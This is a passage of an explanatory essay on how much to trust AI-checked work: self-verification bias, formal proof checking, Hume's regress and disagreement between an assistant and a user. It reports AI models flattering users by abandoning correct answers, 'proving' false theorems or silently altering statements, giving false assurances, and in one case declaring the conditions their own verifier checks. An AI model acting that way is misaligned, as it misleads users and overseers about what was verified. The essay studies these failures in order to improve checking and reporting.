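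*Verification Mirage* (2026) measured this bias on questions about medical images, allowing for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were. All six models tested were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. A model that accepted 30 percent of another model's wrong answers would therefore accept between 50 and 79 percent of comparable ones of its own.

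Sometimes a model can recognize an error but doesn't look for it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested models on errors they could correct when someone else presented them. When the same errors appeared in the models' own output, they failed to correct 64.5 percent on average. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error prompted some models to correct it.

In a new conversation, the model can't see its earlier reasoning, but it is still the same model. *QED* (2026) describes a theorem-proving system that first used one model to write and check proofs in separate calls. The model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, so the system was changed to use a more independent checker.

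In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared pairs of reviews on 30 documents and programs with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the documents and programs found 42.7 percent of the errors. Replacing one of these reviews with one by GPT-5.4 raised the figure to 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the benefit may have come from a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Song also describes the records of the same-model reviews as unverified.

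Asking the same model repeatedly removes errors that vary between attempts, but not those that recur. If a model has an independent 60 percent chance of being right on each attempt, a majority of five attempts will be right 68 percent of the time. If it is always right on 60 percent of questions and always wrong on the others, the majority will be right only 60 percent of the time. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, five programs written by the same model achieved 24 percent of the gain possible if their errors had been independent.

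Some mathematicians who work with AI already treat agreement between models cautiously. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (Liu, 2026) describes a proof about random rotations that GPT-5.6 Sol helped to find in about three days. AI agents challenged parts of the argument, repairs and auditing took another day, and a collaborator ran two more audits with Claude Opus 5. Liu treated agreement among the agents as "evidence for further checking, not as a proof by itself". Liu calls the paper a preliminary report because nobody has finished checking it line by line.

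*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using AI in economic theory, recommends checks that an AI prover can't pass just by getting agreement, such as the kernel of a proof assistant. A kernel would be a useful addition to Liu's audits because it wouldn't accept a step just for sounding plausible.

### When every link has to hold

The confidence that a formal proof provides depends on a chain of conditions. Suppose there is a 0.99 probability that the check ran as reported, 0.999 that the checker is sound, and 0.9 that the formal statement matches the claim. The probability that all three conditions hold is

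$$0.99 \times 0.999 \times 0.9 \approx 0.89.$$

Multiplying is right if each figure is a probability given that the earlier conditions hold. If the figures are separate estimates, the conditions may depend on one another, but the chance that at least one fails still can't exceed the sum of the individual chances of failure, 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.1 = 0.111. All three therefore hold with a probability of at least 0.889. When failures are rare, dependence between the conditions makes little difference to this bound, although it can greatly affect how much a second check adds.

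If all three conditions hold, the claim is true. It may also be true if one fails, so 0.89 is a lower bound on its probability. For example, a formal statement may omit a case in which the theorem still holds. If the claim has a 0.7 probability of being true when at least one condition fails, its overall probability is 0.89 + 0.11 × 0.7, or about 0.97.

The 0.999 might suit a routine lemma, but it would be too high for a surprising result such as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

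The calculation shows where more checking would help most:

| Improvement | Probability that every link holds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.890 |
| Make the checker perfect | 0.891 |
| Confirm that the check ran as reported | 0.899 |
| Raise the chance that the statement matches to 0.99 | 0.979 |

Reading the statement and its definitions adds more confidence than running another kernel, because the kernel is already the most reliable part of the check and the statement and definitions are the least. *Grading the Graders* (2026) offers some support for concentrating on what goes into a check. It traces every verification failure it catalogues to what the verifier was checking, not to the verifier's judgment. In some cases the model under test had supplied the wrong subproblems, or had declared the condition for the verifier to check.

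### Hume's endless series of checks

If every check can fail, someone could demand a check of each check. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that a person who reaches a conclusion should allow for the chance of having reasoned badly. The estimate of that chance is also a judgment that could be wrong, so it needs its own correction, and so on without end. Each correction reduces confidence, and Hume thought the result must be "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

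The argument has infinitely many levels. If each has a 0.99 chance of being sound, the product of these chances falls below one half after 69 levels and approaches zero. But the product can stay high if the chance of error shrinks fast enough from one level to the next. If the chances of error are 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, they add up to less than 0.012, so the probability that every level is sound never falls below 0.988. This example shows that a finite quantity can survive being reduced infinitely many times, although Hume wrote that none could.

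Even when the product falls to zero, it is only a lower bound on the probability of the original belief, because a sum may be right even if the person who added it up has a poor estimate of how often such sums go wrong. Being unsure of an estimate also needn't lower it. If someone thinks the chance that a sum is right is equally likely to be 0.85 or 0.95, the overall probability is 0.9, the same as if they were certain of 0.9.

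Millican's *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason* describes this last point as a standard objection, though many recent writers have defended Hume against it. Millican's own, more basic objection is that reason doesn't oblige anyone to continue the series. A person can recognize that an estimate is fallible without having to estimate the fallibility of every further estimate.

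Philosophers have criticized Hume's argument harshly. *Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes David Stove, who called it "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". But Hume didn't expect anyone to lose all belief. He thought human nature makes people go on believing, and that belief therefore can't depend on reason alone.

Hume's series also includes the doubts about each judgment but leaves out what a further check might find. Suppose a clerk adds up a column correctly 95 percent of the time, and two wrong totals agree one time in ten. If the errors are otherwise independent and two attempts give the same total, the probability that it is right rises from 0.95 to about 0.9997. Someone who only thinks about the clerk's fallibility doesn't have the evidence of a second matching total.

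### Choosing checks that fail differently

Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers look for ways in which several parts could fail together and change the design, rather than relying on chance to make the parts fail differently. Someone checking a disputed claim can do the same by assuming that the claim is false but passed the first check, working out how that could have happened, and choosing a second check that would detect it. In the best case, two checks that each pass 20 percent of false claims never pass the same one. Their correlation is then −0.25, and together they catch more false claims than independent checks would.

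| Pair of checks | How they differ | What both can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and a proof about the code | Tests run the real program on a few inputs; a proof covers all inputs but makes assumptions about the machine | A misunderstanding in both the specification and the expected outputs |
| A prose reading and a formalization | A reader can skip a step but may notice a wrong statement; a proof assistant does the reverse | A definition that the reader and the formalizer misunderstand in the same way |
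| An ordinary computation and interval arithmetic | Intervals reveal rounding errors that ordinary digits hide | A wrong formula |
| Reading a proof and searching for counterexamples | A search doesn't depend on whether the argument sounds convincing | A false step whose counterexamples are hard to find |

Tests and proofs of code differ in what they take for granted. One test with a long enough list would have exposed the overflow that Bentley's proof of binary search missed. A proof can rule out a bug on a date that nobody thought to test. But if the same assistant wrote the specification and the tests, it could make the same mistake in both, such as forgetting that 2100 isn't a leap year.

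A prose reading and a formalization are probably the best pair of checks for a theorem, if the reader works from the original claim. A specialist who knows what the theorem should imply may spot a missing condition in the Lean statement, and Lean rejects a proof that skips a step. If the reader sees only an AI system's explanation of the Lean code, that explanation may repeat any mistake in the code.

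## What an assistant and a user can conclude after a recheck

Five people split a restaurant bill equally after adding a 20 percent tip. One of them works out that each owes $43, but a friend gets $45. The two have often done such sums in their heads and usually agree. When they have disagreed, each has been right half the time. Neither is unusually tired or drunk. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues that the first diner should now consider $43 and $45 about equally likely.

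This is an example of the *conciliatory* view, which holds that people should move toward the opinion of someone who is equally well informed and reliable. On the *steadfast* view, they may often keep their original confidence. Thomas Kelly, for example, argues that if the evidence supports one person's answer, the other has misjudged it, which is a reason to favor the first person's answer. Christensen replies that the disagreement is evidence that somebody made a mistake, but doesn't show who. If two watches of the same make and age show 4:10 and 4:20, wearing one of them is no reason to trust it more.

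In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen calls the rule behind this reply Independence. Under this rule, people judging how far to trust someone else's opinion on a question shouldn't rely on their own reasoning about that question. Someone who reasons "The answer is $43, so my friend must be wrong" breaks the rule.

Kelly objects that conciliation seems to discard the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.2, and one person says 0.2 while the other says 0.8. If they meet at 0.5, the person who reasoned well moves as far as the one who didn't. Christensen answers that the rule covers only the response to the disagreement. The person who said 0.8 misread the original evidence, which still gives them another reason to lower their estimate. If the claim can be rechecked, both people can also look at the evidence again.

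### What a partial recheck changes

Independence does allow people to consider how they reached their answer. If the friend had announced $450, more than the whole bill, the first diner could dismiss it, because comparing a share with the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic. Christensen also imagines a diner who works the sum out on paper, repeats it on a calculator and checks it in several ways, getting $43 each time. This diner can stay confident even if the friend claims to have been just as careful. Ordinary slips are very unlikely, so the most likely explanations for the disagreement are strange ones, such as a joke or a drug. The diner can rule those out more easily for themselves than for the friend.

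How far to move depends on the two error rates. Suppose one diner's method is wrong 1 percent of the time and the other's 10 percent, independently. When their answers differ and one of them is right, the odds in favor of the more careful diner are

$$0.99 \times 0.10 : 0.01 \times 0.90 = 11 : 1.$$

If the assistant and the user have equal error rates, each is equally likely to be right when they disagree. *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) extends the conciliatory view to advisers who are more or less reliable than the person they advise.

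An assistant that reruns its 20 tests checks only 20 dates, while the diner's calculator redoes the whole sum. Because the tests are independent, the assistant can count the 20 passes in its favor, but how much they count depends on how well such tests usually detect the kind of error the user suspects. If the tests can't detect that error, the passes are no reason to trust the assistant over the user about it.

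Unlike Christensen's diners, the user and the assistant also rarely have the same evidence. The user may have watched a music player freeze, and the assistant may have a log of every command it ran. They should exchange this information before considering any compromise between their conclusions.

### Four ways the dispute can go

Suppose the user objects that the date function fails on day 10,593, which is 31 December 2008, and the function hangs when the assistant runs it on that input. The assistant should then withdraw the claim that the function is correct, however many tests have passed. With other failures, the user might have expected the wrong output, but a date function should finish whatever the right date is. The main remaining doubt is whether they ran the delivered version, and they can resolve it by tracing the loop in that version by hand.

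The user shouldn't conclude that the function is wrong on other dates too. A good check of the repair would rerun the old tests and add the last day of several leap years and the days on either side. Those tests would catch the faulty "at least 366" version of the loop, which returns day 0 instead of hanging.

Yang and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent assured a user that its change would create some missing database tables. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent rechecked its own routine only after that, and found that the routine discarded every database command because each one began with a comment.

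Now suppose the assistant reruns the tests and they pass, but none uses the last day of a leap year, which is what worries the user. Say there was a 0.7 chance that the function was correct, a 0.2 chance that it had only the leap-year fault, and a 0.1 chance that it had only some other fault. If the tests catch 70 percent of other faults, the results are:

| Check passed | Chance that the function is correct | Chance of the leap-year fault |
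|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| The 20 tests | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Day 10,593 only | 0.88 | 0 |
| Both | 0.96 | 0 |

The 20 passes make the user's suspicion slightly more likely, because they rule out some of the alternatives. The user therefore has no reason to drop the suspicion, though the assistant doesn't yet have a reason to change working code. Testing day 10,593 once would do more to settle the dispute than the 20 tests together. If the user has only said "it's wrong", the assistant's best next step is to ask which date failed.

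In another version of the dispute, the function turns day 400 into "1981, day 34" and the user insists on day 35. The assistant has assumed that day 1 is 1 January 1980, while the user's clock counts that date as day 0. Both have calculated correctly, so neither should lose confidence in the arithmetic. More tests won't settle the dispute, because each party would expect different answers. They need a fact about the clock, such as the number it shows today. If it shows what the user expects, the assistant should change the function, since the user needs code that works with that clock.

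Misunderstandings like this are common. *IssueLighter* (2026), a study of 520 issue reports, found that user misunderstanding was the most common reason bug reports were invalid. That doesn't mean most bug reports come from misunderstandings. An unclear description can also cause a misunderstanding as easily as careless reading can.

Finally, the assistant and user may be unable to run the check, perhaps because the code needs a chip that neither has. They are then like the diners before anyone takes out a calculator, and each should move toward the other's view by an amount that depends on their track records. The relevant record is how often each has been right when they disagreed, which can differ greatly from overall accuracy. Suppose an assistant gives 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and the user objects to 30 of each. The assistant is right 95 percent of the time overall but only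 half the time when the user objects.

Even then, they can often find a substitute for the missing check, such as copying the loop into a program that runs on an ordinary computer or tracing one suspicious date by hand. A trace that reaches a state the loop can't leave is as conclusive as a failed test of that code. Without such a result, the assistant should call the function untested, and repeating the same argument should not make either of them more confident.

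### How assistants respond to objections

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes factual sycophancy as giving a user's unsupported assertion more weight than it warrants. On the conciliatory view, a reliable user's objection deserves some weight even without a reason, so the mistake is in how much weight the assistant gives it. An assistant can also give an objection too little weight.

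Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, measured how often models "prove" false theorems that users give them. They had a model turn each of 501 competition problems from 2025 into a plausible false statement, and an Olympiad medalist checked the results. One original problem was to find every function with a certain property. The only such function is zero everywhere, but the altered version was to prove that a nonzero one exists.

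GPT-5 did best, but still produced a "proof" of the false statement 28.5 percent of the time, and DeepSeek V3.1 did so 70.1 percent of the time. On the problems that required proofs, GPT-5's rate was 21 percent when it could solve the original problem and 47 percent when it couldn't. A model is more likely to accept a false statement when the subject is hard for it. Telling models to check the statement first made these false proofs less common but didn't eliminate them.

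The best models have improved greatly since then. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, asked models to prove false statements from research mathematics, most recently ones that new papers had refuted. In 168 responses to the August 2026 set, GPT-6 Astra never claimed a proof. It identified the statement as false 77 times and said that it couldn't prove the statement 91 times.

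Other models did worse. A model that always admitted it had no proof would score 66.7 percent, but Gemini 4 Argon scored 54.2 percent on the August set and 39.8 percent on the October set. To score that low, a model has to claim some false proofs or silently change some statements into ones it can prove. A silent change creates the same confusion as the two conventions for day 1, except that the user doesn't know the statement has changed. The test asks only for an attempt, so it doesn't show how the models would respond to a user who insisted.

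*Certainty robustness* (2026) tested how models respond to insistence without evidence by telling them "You are wrong!" after they had answered. It reports that correct answers fell from 131 to 49 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 133 to 114 for GPT-5.2, and from 169 to 166 for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 93 correct answers and corrected 11 wrong ones.

Pushback without a reason can also help. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked small open models multiple-choice questions and replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When it could answer at length, Qwen3-4B abandoned 13.6 percent of its right answers but corrected 43.2 percent of its wrong ones. It had first answered 660 of 1,000 questions correctly, so it lost about 90 right answers and gained about 147, raising its accuracy by 5.7 points. When it had to reply in at most 96 tokens, it corrected only 12.3 percent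 of its wrong answers, and its accuracy didn't improve.

If a model corrects a share c of its wrong answers and abandons a share k of its right ones, pushback helps only while its initial accuracy is below

$$\frac{c}{c+k}.$$

For Qwen3-4B this is 76 percent. A model with the same two rates that started at 95 percent accuracy would lose about 11 points, because it would have many right answers to abandon and few wrong ones to correct. Stronger models may have better rates. *Not One Belief* (2026) is less encouraging. It reports that empty challenges make models abandon correct answers but don't lead them to correct wrong ones. Differences in how long the models could reason may explain part of the disagreement with Lee.

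Coding agents can damage working code in response to a complaint. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, describes an agent whose code passed all 153 tests. After a complaint that named no failing case, the agent rewrote the code, and the new version failed three of the tests. When Bui had five Gemini models review patches under mistaken criticism, they wrongly reversed themselves in 9 to 28 percent of cases on one benchmark.

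Bui then had each agent write down its main claims, the evidence for them and its confidence before it read the user's reply. The agent kept well-supported work and asked which case had failed when the complaint was vague, and ran a check when the complaint was specific. Wrong reversals in that patch review fell to 0.2 percent or less. Writing the same notes after reading the complaint gave very little of the benefit. In a small test on professional reports, though, Gemini 4 Argon did slightly worse with the method.

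Christensen's careful diner could have explained why the method was reliable before seeing the bill. Notes written before a complaint have a similar advantage, because the agent can't adjust its account of the evidence to suit the user. But the notes don't broaden the evidence. An agent that records "20 tests passed" with high confidence, but not which dates the tests used, may still dismiss a good objection.

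Agents also tend to comply when nobody has alleged a mistake. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked Codex and Claude Code to refactor code that was already clean, that is, to reorganize it without changing what it does. Most of the improvement came in the first of ten rounds, but the agents left the code alone in only 454 of 3,000 rounds in total. Some resumed editing after declaring the work finished. The simulated user was deliberately unreasonable, and a request to refactor isn't a claim that the code is wrong. Still, an edit that follows a complaint is weak evidence that the complaint was right.

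Making an assistant more stubborn isn't a good solution. In Bui's experiments, instructions to stand firm reduced wrong reversals only by making agents reject valid hints. Lee found the same trade-off when altering Qwen3-4B's internal activity. One adjustment stopped the model from abandoning right answers but cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8 to 1.5 percent. In the date dispute, a stubborn assistant would answer the leap-year objection with "all 20 tests pass" and leave the bug in place.

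### Taking a machine-checked result on trust

An assistant might instead offer a formal proof that the date function is correct. Few users could follow the proof, so most would have to decide whether to trust the result.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts claims that Lean has verified but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority". Friedman believes them much as people believe other reliable testimony, but wouldn't claim to know they are true without studying the arguments. Friedman describes a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who resists being convinced until the argument leaves no choice. Lean automates the skeptic's role, but a reader who sees only the certificate has had no objections answered and doesn't understand why the theorem is true.

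*When science communicators spread misinformation* (sunshowers, 2026) argues that formal systems are useful because they separate validity from understanding. The post responds to an astrophysicist's joke about an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis that is too long for anyone to check. People can run a checker on the proof even though they can't read all of it.

Both points seem right, and they matter for different purposes. Someone who reads "Lean accepted it" relies on whoever reported the result, while someone who runs the checker relies on software, as the diners would if they settled their argument with a calculator. Neither needs to understand the proof to have good reason to believe the formal statement. The checker's result also doesn't depend on the reasoning the two parties dispute, so it can break a tie between them.

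*Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) discusses a thought experiment by the mathematician Terence Tao. An AI produces a cancer treatment with a formal certificate of correctness and a successful phase 3 trial, but nobody understands how the AI found it. Critics said that a patient with advanced cancer would obviously accept it. The certificate and the trial are good reasons to use the treatment, but they don't help a researcher who wants to adapt it to another disease. Similarly, a user can rely on a verified date function without understanding the proof, but will need to understand the code to adapt it to another calendar.

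Trusting the checker is also not a reason to trust the statement it checked. El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured the ten results that OpenAI published in August. The proofs that Lean checks take up 20.6 megabytes, while the statements that people have to read take up only 55.6 kilobytes. But those statements contain 218 custom definitions, and judging them takes an expert. A user without that expertise also has to trust whoever read the definitions.

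### Reporting what was checked

El Louadi proposes standard disclosures for machine-generated mathematics. A report on a disputed program can be much simpler. Yang and colleagues require the evidence to match a claim's scope, its conditions and the state of the work it describes. For the date function, a good report might read:

> I ran the 20 original tests on the delivered version and also tested it on the last day of every leap year from 1980 to 2096. All the tests passed. I haven't tested dates after 2099 or run the function on the player. I assumed that day 1 is 1 January 1980. The function is wrong if it hangs or disagrees with the calendar on even one date.

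The user can see at once whether the report covers the reason for doubt. If the report states how days are numbered, a user whose player counts 1 January 1980 as day 0 can correct the assumption without reading the code. A report on a formal proof should likewise state the theorem that Lean accepted, the results the proof assumes, and any definitions that nobody has compared with the original claim.

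Some users who ask whether a function works will find a list of exceptions unhelpful, because it can look like a way to avoid blame. This complaint is fair when the caution is vague. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that when models correct users' false statements, they mix agreement with disagreement in ways that obscure the correction. "Your concern is valid, although the function should generally work" has the same fault. A specific exception, such as "I haven't tested dates after 2099", is as definite as "all tests passed", and the user can act on it.

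An assistant also shouldn't list a gap it can easily close. If testing a date in 2101 takes a second, it should run the test. It can't list everything it hasn't checked, so it should mention the gaps most likely to matter.

Leaving out an important gap also creates extra work. Yang and colleagues traced cases in which a user noticed that a report was unfaithful. Dealing with the report took 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time on average.

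How much checking and reporting is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Let P be the probability that the code is correct, d the share of remaining errors that another check would catch, L the cost of an error and C the cost of the check. The check is worth running if

$$(1-P)\,d\,L > C.$$

Suppose the date function is for a throwaway script, and P is 0.88. An error would waste ten minutes, and a further check would take five minutes and catch half of the remaining errors. The check would save 0.6 minutes on average, so it isn't worth running. "It passed 20 ordinary dates, but I didn't test leap years" would be a sufficient report.

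Now suppose the function sets due dates in a payment system, where an error would cost $100,000. Even if P is 0.98, a $500 check with a 50 percent chance of catching any remaining error prevents an average loss of $1,000. Such checks are worth running until the chance of an error falls to 1 percent. The report should also identify the tested version and the person who confirmed the specification, because someone else may have to decide whether to release the code.

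The right response to a complaint also depends on the stakes. Bui weighs the harm of breaking working code against the harm of leaving a real fault in place. In an invented example, one agent wrongly changes good code after 20 percent of mistaken complaints and misses 10 percent of real faults. A firmer agent wrongly changes good code after only 2 percent of mistaken complaints but misses 60 percent of real faults. If half of all complaints are valid, the firmer agent is better only when breaking good code does at least 2.8 times as much harm as missing a fault. If only one complaint in ten is valid, it is better even when the two harms are equal. In a payment system both mistakes are serious, so after an unexplained complaint the assistant should usually leave the live code alone and look for a failing input on a copy.
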